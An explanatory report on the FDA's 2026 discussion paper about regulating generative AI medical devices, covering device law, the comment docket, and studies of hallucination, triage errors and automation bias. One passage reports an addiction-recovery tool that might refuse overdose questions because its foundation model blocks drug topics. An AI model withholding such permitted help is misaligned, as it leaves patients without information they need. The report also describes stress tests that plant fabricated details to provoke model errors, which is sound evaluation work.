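# The FDA's August 2026 request for feedback on regulating generative AI medical devices

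## What the FDA asked, and the device rules it starts from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices sold in the United States, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and include a good deal of software. On 18 August 2026 it published a 30-page discussion paper, "Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices", with 26 questions for the public. The questions are about devices that use generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces new text, images or other content. Anyone could comment on Regulations.gov, under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874, until 19 October 2026.

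The paper came from the Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). In its press release, the FDA linked the effort to a Trump administration priority of using AI to bring medical products to market sooner. CDRH director Michelle Tarver said in the release that she wanted an approach that protects patients, advances innovation and might serve as a model for regulators abroad.

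According to the FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not propose or carry out any change of policy. It also does not tell companies what evidence the FDA will expect in future applications, and it takes no position on whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under its existing legal powers or would need new ones from Congress.

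FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law. It does not bind companies, but they usually follow it. The FDA normally issues a draft for comment before the final version, and a discussion paper comes a step before the draft. Many in the industry had expected the draft, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Nothing in the paper commits the FDA to using the answers it collects as a review standard, although Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, tells companies in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that those answers will become the standard its reviewers hold them to. The law firm Arnold & Porter says more cautiously, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),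 that the feedback will probably help shape what the FDA later expects.

### Generative AI and foundation models

Most AI in authorized devices does one narrow job, such as outlining a tumor on a scan or turning a patient's records into a risk score, and the same input generally gives the same output. By contrast, a language model, the most common type of generative model, learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and then builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to what is likely to follow. That choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The model will also respond to almost any question, including ones its makers never tried. Some of its answers are fluent but false, an error called hallucination.

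The FDA described the regulatory side of this in a briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Developers train these models on datasets so large that they typically cannot know everything in them. Many of the models are foundation models, general-purpose systems that other companies can use to build different products. In the FDA's example, one foundation model could underlie both a tool that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The foundation model's developer usually has no medical device in mind, and is usually a different company from the sponsor, which seeks authorization for the device and is responsible for it. The sponsor may therefore have to vouch for a device built around a model that it did not train, cannot fully inspect and does not control.

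Few generative AI devices have come before the FDA so far. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device. Innolitics, however, points to software from UpDoc, cleared on 23 December 2025, that uses a language model to talk with patients. The two accounts may differ because of how they define a generative AI device. The FDA's 2024 briefing counted a product as one only if the generative model was integral to the device's output or functionality, and Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Even so, conversation seems to be part of the product's functionality, so the distinction is less clear than the spokesperson's statement suggests.

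More generative tools are on the way. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to several, including software from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary for interpreting chest X-rays and drafting radiology reports. The status gives companies closer contact with reviewers during development, but not permission to sell.

### The 26 questions

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a specialist's commentary on the paper, Lenz (2026) sorts the questions into five groups. The question numbers in the table come from Innolitics' account and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

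| Subject | What the FDA is asking about | Questions include |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of risk | Rating a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do | 1 to 4 |
| Evaluation before marketing | Examining a device somewhat as the profession examines clinicians, with standard tests and then a check under clinical conditions | 7 to 12, and 16 |
| Monitoring and changes after marketing | Accepting more uncertainty at the outset in return for monitoring (18); using software to supervise software (20); which changes a sponsor may handle internally (22); changes made by the foundation model's developer (24) | 18, 20, 22, 24 |
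| Foundation model files | A voluntary, confidential file about a model that its developer could lodge with the FDA and sponsors could cite | 25 |
| Agentic systems | Devices that plan and carry out several steps, often with outside tools | 26 at most, if the numbers follow this order |

That list omits the question a developer would probably ask first, which is whether its product counts as a medical device. Covington complains that the paper does not specify which features put some health uses of generative AI outside device regulation, though it acknowledges that such uses exist.

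The FDA told respondents that they could choose which questions to answer, based on their expertise, and could answer them in part. Some questions will therefore get much fuller responses than others. The Chamber says it chose the points that matter most to its members. Innolitics advised companies with time for only one answer to choose Question 18, which is about accepting less evidence before marketing in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has promoted that approach since 2024. A large number of replies to Question 18 would show where money is at stake, but not necessarily where the science is most uncertain.

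### How the United States regulates medical devices

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and if it does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. Congress has excluded certain software functions. The FDA calls the maker's purpose the intended use, and judges it from the label, advertising, statements by the company's representatives and the circumstances of sale, so a sponsor cannot settle it with a single carefully worded statement. A heart-rate app for joggers is ordinarily not a device, but the same app becomes one if the company offers it for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

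That explains the paper's statement, quoted by Innolitics, that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." The first difficulty with applying this system to generative AI is that a chatbot its sponsor labels as a source of insulin advice can also answer questions about chest pain. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA warned that when a product's intended use can't be determined, the agency may struggle to classify the product and decide which requirements apply.

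The next step is to classify the device by risk. Class I holds low-risk products such as elastic bandages. Their makers must meet the "general controls" that apply to every device, such as registering with the FDA, labeling honestly and reporting serious injuries. The FDA reviews few Class I devices before sale. Class II holds moderate-risk devices, including nearly all the AI software the FDA has authorized. For these the agency can add "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular performance test or a warning on the label. Class III holds devices, such as implantable pacemakers, that support life or could do grave harm if they failed, and for which the FDA doesn't have enough information to rely on the lighter controls.

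The most common route to market for a device that needs review is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The sponsor must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the sponsor's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory and software testing is often enough, without a clinical trial. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device, which can then serve as a predicate for later products. UpDoc's software reached the market this way.

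A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law puts it in Class III by default, however low its risk. Through a De Novo request, the sponsor can ask the FDA to reclassify the device, arguing that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type in Class I or II, normally with special controls that later makers of the same type must also meet. The first product authorized this way therefore determines much of what its competitors will have to prove, and they can cite it as a predicate in a 510(k).

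Class III devices usually need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The sponsor must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, and can't rely on its similarity to another product. In most cases, this evidence has to come from clinical trials. The sponsor must also give a full account of how it makes the device, and FDA staff commonly inspect the factory. The FDA can attach conditions to its approval, such as a further study after launch. To make later changes that affect safety or effectiveness, the sponsor needs the FDA's agreement through a supplement to the original application.

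All three routes rely on the sponsor's quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, builds, checks and corrects its products. Since February 2026, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. For most devices above Class I, and for all device software, the sponsor must write down what the device has to do, verify that the finished design does it, validate that the result meets users' needs, and control every later change to the design. Lenz sees a gap in the last step for generative AI. The regulation relies on a design change to prompt new verification after release, but a generative device may change continuously, or perform worse, without any distinct change to prompt it.

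Once a device is on sale, a manufacturer that learns it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury must report this to the FDA, generally within 30 days. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that could do the same if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they repair or withdraw devices to reduce a risk to health, and the FDA can order formal surveillance studies for some Class II and III products. A company needs a new 510(k) to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covers the change.

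Much of this reporting depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. That is reasonable for a broken infusion pump, but a chatbot that has become slightly worse at recognizing sepsis may leave no single incident to report. The FDA also does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it has little control over whether, or how closely, doctors check a device's output.

### Earlier consultations

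The FDA took a similar path with an earlier generation of AI. In 2019 it published a discussion paper on machine-learning software that changes after sale, followed by an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later. But Covington notes that the FDA authorized the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as early as 2020, well before Congress wrote the idea into law and before any guidance described it. Companies may therefore first learn the FDA's view of generative AI from its decision on a competitor's product.

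The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative AI. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA was franker about its legal powers than in the 2026 paper. It committed to developing approaches under its current authorities while also exploring options that might need new ones. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that committee members debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these devices, and that some questioned whether the FDA should get involved at all. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance probably mattered more than national.

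The device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had adequate tools to regulate devices before and after they reach the market, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked a narrower question about how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It sought practical experience as well as recommendations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The request covered generative AI, according to *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on AI-Enabled Medical Device Performance*, a notice from another law firm, Katten. The FDA received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients called for stronger reporting once devices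 are on the market, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to keep to its existing frameworks.

The advisory committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices that use generative AI. Much of the worry was about products outside the FDA's control. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

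### The comments

The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article on the competing views in the docket. The 2025 request drew about a fifth as many. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the 2026 comments came from patients, providers and medical technology firms. Many provider groups responded. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, they argue, the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Medical groups took much the same position on real-world reporting a year earlier.

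The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, called for oversight in proportion to risk. So did ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, which also asked for clear lines of accountability, according to Targeted News Service. In its letter to Tarver, dated the day of the deadline, the Chamber claims to represent the widest range of interests: device manufacturers, foundation model providers, health systems and the employers who pay for workers' health coverage. Those members may not all want the same thing, since a hospital and a model developer have opposite interests in who pays when a device fails.

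The 500 comments are a poor guide to the balance of opinion. Anyone may file, so the commenters are not a representative sample, and one letter can represent thousands of companies or a single patient. The docket is better evidence of which arguments exist and who is willing to make them than of how many people hold each view.

The health department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the consultation would "inform the development of future guidance", but gave no date. CDRH's list of guidance "under construction" at the time included a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Covington infers from the 2019 precedent that formal policy on generative AI in general could be several months or several years away.

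## Risks the FDA sees in generative AI devices

The FDA treats generative AI devices separately in part because they may accept open-ended input, handle several subtasks in one product and give different outputs for similar prompts. Many also rely on another company's model. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists four resulting risks from the agency's discussion paper: hallucinations that look authentic, uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use, little visibility into third-party foundation models, and performance that declines from testing to real use or over the product's life.

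The behavior that creates these risks also produces the devices' benefits. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper lists more personalized outputs, better adaptation to unfamiliar inputs, easier interaction and support for more complex decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds better diagnosis, wider access to care in underserved communities and less paperwork for clinicians. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA described a chatbot that takes a patient's story in free text, along with laboratory values and vital signs, and suggests possible diagnoses, even for a combination of findings that may never have come up during development. Replacing the free text with a fixed form would make the chatbot much easier to test but would remove much of its benefit.

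### How the features cause harm

A conventional risk calculator has separate boxes for age and blood pressure, and can reject an impossible value. A chatbot may receive "my sugar's been funny and I feel awful" from someone with diabetes who doesn't think to mention that he has been vomiting. Without a follow-up question, it will miss this sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The paper's proposed tests, as Innolitics describes them, check for missing follow-up questions and for "premature closure", or settling on a diagnosis too early.

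The FDA also warned in its briefing that a slight change of phrasing can produce a different response. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patient messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant language, and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. The altered messages led to 7 to 9% more recommendations that patients manage their problem at home. People who write hesitantly or make typing mistakes could therefore get worse advice for the same symptoms.

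Even identically worded questions can get different answers. A parent who asks twice about a feverish infant might be told "go to the emergency department" the first time and "call the pediatrician in the morning" the second. If the second answer does harm, the sponsor may not be able to reproduce it. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. The FDA's briefing lists temperature among the design details a sponsor might have to supply.

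Combining several subtasks in one product creates a different problem, because an error in one can carry into the next. Suppose a pediatric assistant reads a child's weight from a note, calculates a dose and drafts instructions for the parents. If it reads 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the dose will be 2.2 times the correct amount, even though the arithmetic is right and the instructions are clear. An excellent average score across all three subtasks could hide dangerous errors in reading weights.

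Hallucinations are dangerous mainly because they look like correct output. If a discharge summary includes a made-up penicillin allergy, it looks the same as a real one, and the next doctor may choose a less effective antibiotic because of it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether patients face more risk than professionals, since they may lack the knowledge to recognize an incorrect output. But professionals can also be unable to recognize errors. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency singles out laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing, where users often can't check the basis of a result. For example, a cardiologist can question a written interpretation of a heart rhythm, but has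 little to go on if the software misreports the electrical signal itself.

Invented content also makes a product's intended use less clear. In 2024, the FDA gave the example of a tool that summarizes conversations between doctors and patients. If the tool hallucinates, it may add a diagnosis that nobody raised, which is something its maker never intended it to do. Another example from the briefing was an app that tells people whether the medical literature reports an interaction between a drug and an herb. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone because they pose little risk. A generative version might also recommend a different combination, which amounts to treatment advice.

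The same problem can also develop gradually over a conversation. A patient might begin by asking what a blood thinner does and, ten messages later, have instructions about skipping a dose before a tooth extraction, without any reply seeming to depart from the one before it. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering whether to assess such devices over realistic whole conversations.

A foundation model gives a device behavior that its sponsor didn't design. Hall Render reports that the model may determine which topics a device won't discuss, how it formats answers and which version is running. For example, a tool for people recovering from opioid addiction might not answer questions about overdose because the model's developer blocked discussion of illegal drugs. The FDA's briefing says that a company building on a foundation model may also struggle to identify or correct bias from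 the training data. If that data included few descriptions of rashes on dark skin, a dermatology assistant could miss them without its sponsor knowing why. Long-standing FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, which the briefing quotes as a parallel, still leaves the manufacturer responsible.

Finally, a device can get worse after it passes its tests. The sponsor may change the prompts, safety filters or document retrieval, and the model's developer may change the model. Even if nobody changes the device, the conditions in which it is used can change. For example, an antibiotic adviser that still retrieves last year's guideline will give worse advice once local bacteria become resistant to the recommended drug. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for supplying products that keep working well, but in her experience "that's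 not always happening."

### Why sampling the inputs breaks down

Software testers try a representative sample of a complex program's possible inputs and infer how the product will do on the rest. The paper, in the passage that Eglovitch quotes, says that for generative AI devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this to be practical. The briefing similarly called it unreasonable in 2024 to evaluate every conceivable input.

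The number of possible inputs is enormous. A tester can run all 1,024 combinations of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, but a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences. Although most of those are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Testing a sample of cases can work even when the number of possible inputs is enormous. The number of possible chest X-ray images is astronomical, yet a company can test software that reads X-rays on a few thousand scans from several hospitals and estimate its error rate quite well. The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases are in the sample, and hardly at all on how many exist. But the sample must resemble future use, which is hard to achieve for open-ended devices. Before launch, nobody knows what people will ask. Once people are using the device, each question depends partly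 on the previous answer, so a stored list of questions can't fully represent a conversation.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a device makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 independent test cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases.) At that rate, a device that holds 100,000 conversations a day could still make up to 100 dangerous errors daily. The result also applies only to the mix of cases tested. A sponsor that wanted the same assurance for each of 50 subtasks would need 150,000 cases, and a clinician may need to grade each free-text answer.

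Testing takes even more work because a device can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to a particular question one time in 20. A single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten independent runs will still miss it about 60% of the time. A good answer to one phrasing also does not guarantee a good answer to another, as the altered patient messages showed.

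So the FDA's conclusion holds, although the number of possible inputs is only part of the reason. A sponsor can still learn something from sampling if the device is narrow and its users are well understood, such as one that drafts reports for a single type of scan. The FDA acknowledges in its briefing that current quantitative methods may still apply to some generative devices, particularly if the sponsor controls the inputs or outputs. These methods are weakest for broad conversational products.

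The paper acknowledges that a generative AI device's outputs vary, but Lenz points out that it doesn't discuss how to write design inputs for such a device. Design inputs are the written statement of what the device has to do, and under the quality rules, a company derives its pass marks from them. Without them, a tester could collect any number of answers and have no agreed way to decide which ones fail. Lenz thinks the paper arguably should have addressed design inputs before risk and testing.

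### Measured rates of error

How often do these failures happen? Published rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, largely because researchers have measured different things.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a low hallucination rate. GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from consultations in 18 configurations, and clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences they checked. Of these hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. About one sentence in 150 therefore contained a major hallucination. At that rate, a clinic producing 30-sentence notes might find one in about every five notes if the errors were evenly spread. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%. They are discussed less than hallucinations, and a reader who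 wasn't at the consultation is unlikely to notice one.

In an experiment published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, Omar and colleagues tried to provoke errors by giving six models 300 clinical vignettes, each containing one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50 to 82% of cases. Instructing them to use only clinically validated information cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature setting made no significant difference. These rates overstate what a clinic would see, because most real records don't contain fictitious tests. But they suggest that a device can add detail to a mistake already in the record, such as a wrong diagnosis copied from an old note, and make it seem more authoritative.

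In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on 222 questions of the kind people take to a primary care doctor. Physicians assessed the 888 answers and judged 5% of Claude's unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B. The share of answers with some kind of problem ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

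All of these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may well do better. The studies also tested general-purpose models with, at most, custom instructions, whereas a sponsor would add its own safety filters and medical sources. The studies therefore support the FDA's view that these kinds of failure are real, but they are weaker evidence of how often a device submitted in 2027 would fail.

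### Triage by consumer chatbots

The FDA asks about two kinds of error in devices that advise people where to seek care. Under-escalation can delay treatment that someone needs. Over-escalation causes unnecessary care, anxiety and strain on services. According to Hall Render, the FDA also identifies a risk that over-escalation will lead people to stop trusting the device. For example, a parent whom an app has sent to the emergency department three times for a child's cold may ignore it when the child has meningitis.

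*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT Health both underestimated and overestimated how urgently patients needed care. OpenAI launched the consumer service in January 2026, and the FDA has not authorized it as a device. The researchers used 60 vignettes written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. They tested 16 versions of each, for example changing the patient's race or adding a barrier to care, which produced 960 responses. In emergencies, 52% of responses recommended care that was not urgent enough. The service recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For non-urgent complaints, about 65% of its recommendations were too urgent.

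When a vignette had a friend or relative play down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases also rose almost twelvefold, mostly toward less urgent care. Such irrelevant reassurance is an example of the open-input problem, since people do write things like "my wife thinks it's just heartburn."

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro et al., 2026) disputes how much of this would happen in ordinary use. It objects that the test, like an exam, made the service choose one of four lettered options and kept it from asking questions. The study ran 17 scenarios on five newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Messages written the way patients write raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and all five models sent the patient with ketoacidosis to emergency care.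 The study is a partial replication and did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so it doesn't overturn the original finding. But it shows that measured risk can depend heavily on the test's format, which makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often real users would get bad advice.

A chatbot that does well alone may still fail when a person uses it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) describes a study that gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion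 from several that the chatbot offered. The study used older models and imaginary illnesses, but testing a model alone will probably still miss much of the risk, which lies in the exchange between person and device.

### Reliance on wrong answers

Many plans for using AI safely assume that a clinician will catch its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.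 The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial was small, and doctors might be more careful with a real patient than with a written case and a time limit. But doctors in a busy clinic have less time to think, and those in the trial had far more training in AI than most. Because the errors were planted, the trial can't show how often the problem would arise in practice, which depends on how often the device is wrong. It measured how well doctors guarded against the device's errors, and they let many through.

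This gives some support to the provider groups in Vaidya's article that want developers, not doctors, held responsible. If doctors can't reliably catch errors, making them liable for the ones they miss won't prevent many, and sponsors have a weaker defense in saying that a professional makes the final decision. According to Innolitics, the FDA includes automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the problems it would look for in testing a device's communication.

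### What changed after 2024, and what commenters would add

All four risks in the 2026 paper were already in the FDA's 2024 briefing, but the emphasis has changed. The briefing focused on the technology inside the device and how it affected classification, including the size of the training data, the bias it might carry, and "unlocked" models that keep changing after release. At the time, the FDA had never authorized an unlocked AI device. In the 2026 paper, the FDA pays more attention to the people using the device. It asks whether they can judge an output, what happens as a conversation gets longer and, as Arnold & Porter notes, whether a tool is riskier when used by a generalist than by a specialist. The evidence on lay users and on doctors' reliance supports that change.

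Bias is less prominent than it was, although the proposed tests include performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate, complains in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. An autistic patient may describe pain in unusual terms or take a figure of speech literally, and tests by dialect or literacy level would not necessarily show how a device responds.

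The briefing also raised the possibility that generative AI is sometimes the wrong tool. If a product is meant to give patients known facts, generating new text adds a risk of falsehood that a database lookup doesn't have. The FDA urged manufacturers to compare the two before choosing. The comparison would probably favor the database for the herb and drug app.

The Chamber thinks the FDA may overstate the danger of products for patients. It urges the agency not to presume that a function is riskier simply because a patient uses it, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. A blanket presumption would miss that distinction, which is a fair one. But the people in Bean and colleagues' experiment had trouble even working out what might be wrong and where to go. A tool that only informs can still lead someone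 to stay at home and wait for an appointment that may come too late. The Chamber agrees with the FDA that needless referrals count as harm, and wants the risk assessment to weigh errors in both directions.

Several people outside the industry see more danger in products the paper doesn't cover. Owens told MedTech Dive that she sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. The triage evidence partly supports their concern, since it comes from consumer chatbots that people can already use without FDA review.

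## Deciding whether a generative AI function is a medical device

People can use those chatbots without FDA review because a product's risk is rated only if the product is a medical device. The discussion paper doesn't settle which products are devices. Hall Render points out that the paper matters only for functions that already meet the legal definition. A developer who is unsure has to turn to the statute and to two guidance documents that the FDA revised in January 2026.

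### The definition and its exclusions

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk lifestyle products, quotes the statutory definition of a device, which depends on a product's purpose, not its technology. The FDA can therefore say in its August 2026 request for feedback that it regulates devices, not generative AI as such. A spreadsheet sold for calculating chemotherapy doses could be a device, while a generative tool that writes a hospital's staff rota is not. The definition also has no threshold of harm. A tongue depressor is a device, but a program that types up referral letters may not be, even if a mistake in a letter could be fatal.

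Congress narrowed the definition on 13 December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar, list the five kinds of software function that it removed:

- administrative support for a health care facility
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease
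- electronic patient records
- transfer, storage, conversion or display of data and results
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals make decisions about patients

The exclusions apply to functions, not whole products, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions. In that case the FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function.

### The four criteria for decision support

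The decision support exclusion matters most for generative tools sold to doctors. To qualify, a function must meet all four criteria. The FDA (2026) interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The examples in the table are the FDA's.

| What the law requires | Meets the criterion | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | Using a single blood glucose result from the record | Using a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
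| It works with medical information, about the patient or in general | Symptoms, discharge summaries, practice guidelines | Genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | A sepsis alarm, or any advice to patients |
| The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it | Kidney failure treatments matched to named guidelines | A ranked list of depression treatments without the full study reports |

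Because of the rule on images and signals, the FDA can treat two products differently even if they produce the same text. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a suggested diagnosis, but software that drafts the same report by reading the scan itself is a device that the FDA will regulate.

Independent review is the hardest criterion for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language how it built and tested the software and what data it relied on, even if the software is proprietary. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data for the doctor. The FDA does not accept that a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions remains a device no matter how clear its explanations are.

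### What changed in January 2026

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 decision support guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Under that guidance, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, non-device software could offer a doctor a list of treatments but not a single one. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, as the National Law Review notes, and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction.

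Software that gives a doctor only one recommendation is still a device under the new version. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program remains regulated if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, which software must still meet to qualify for enforcement discretion.

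Another of the FDA's examples is close to a generative product. The software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest diagnoses to a professional, and may suggest just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The diagnostic chatbot in the agency's 2024 briefing used much the same information. Such a chatbot might now need no FDA review if its user were a doctor who could review the basis for its suggestions.

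The condition that only one option be appropriate is easier to apply to narrow software. The maker of a heart risk calculator can check before launch whether the condition is met, but a chatbot's developer can't check this for every question a doctor might ask. The FDA doesn't explain what happens if the chatbot names one antibiotic when three would be appropriate.

The agency revised its wellness policy on the same day. By law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA instead applies enforcement discretion to software that links lifestyle to a disease, such as a sleep tracker that "may help living well with anxiety", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The revised policy also covers some non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose, if the results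 are only for wellness and don't guide specific clinical action. These products may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, but may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

A product loses its wellness status if its labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes treatment guidance. Because functionality counts, a chatbot that gives treatment guidance can lose this status even if it is marketed carefully. However, the FDA put this rule in a passage about sensors, so it's uncertain how strictly the agency would apply it to a product that only converses with users.

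### Four products

An ambient note-taker, or AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If it does only that, it is probably not a device, since writing up a visit is neither diagnosis nor treatment. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and Innolitics answers "Possibly not" when asked whether a scribe is a device under the paper. Their caution is reasonable because developers can easily add other functions to a scribe. If it suggests a diagnosis or a prescription, that function must meet the four criteria separately. If it also analyzes the patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis, it is a device, because the FDA counts that as analyzing a signal.

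The FDA's 2024 example of a summarizing tool that hallucinates a diagnosis is harder to classify. A rare mistake probably doesn't make the tool a device, but the argument that it isn't one gets weaker if the maker knows the tool regularly makes such mistakes and sells it anyway.

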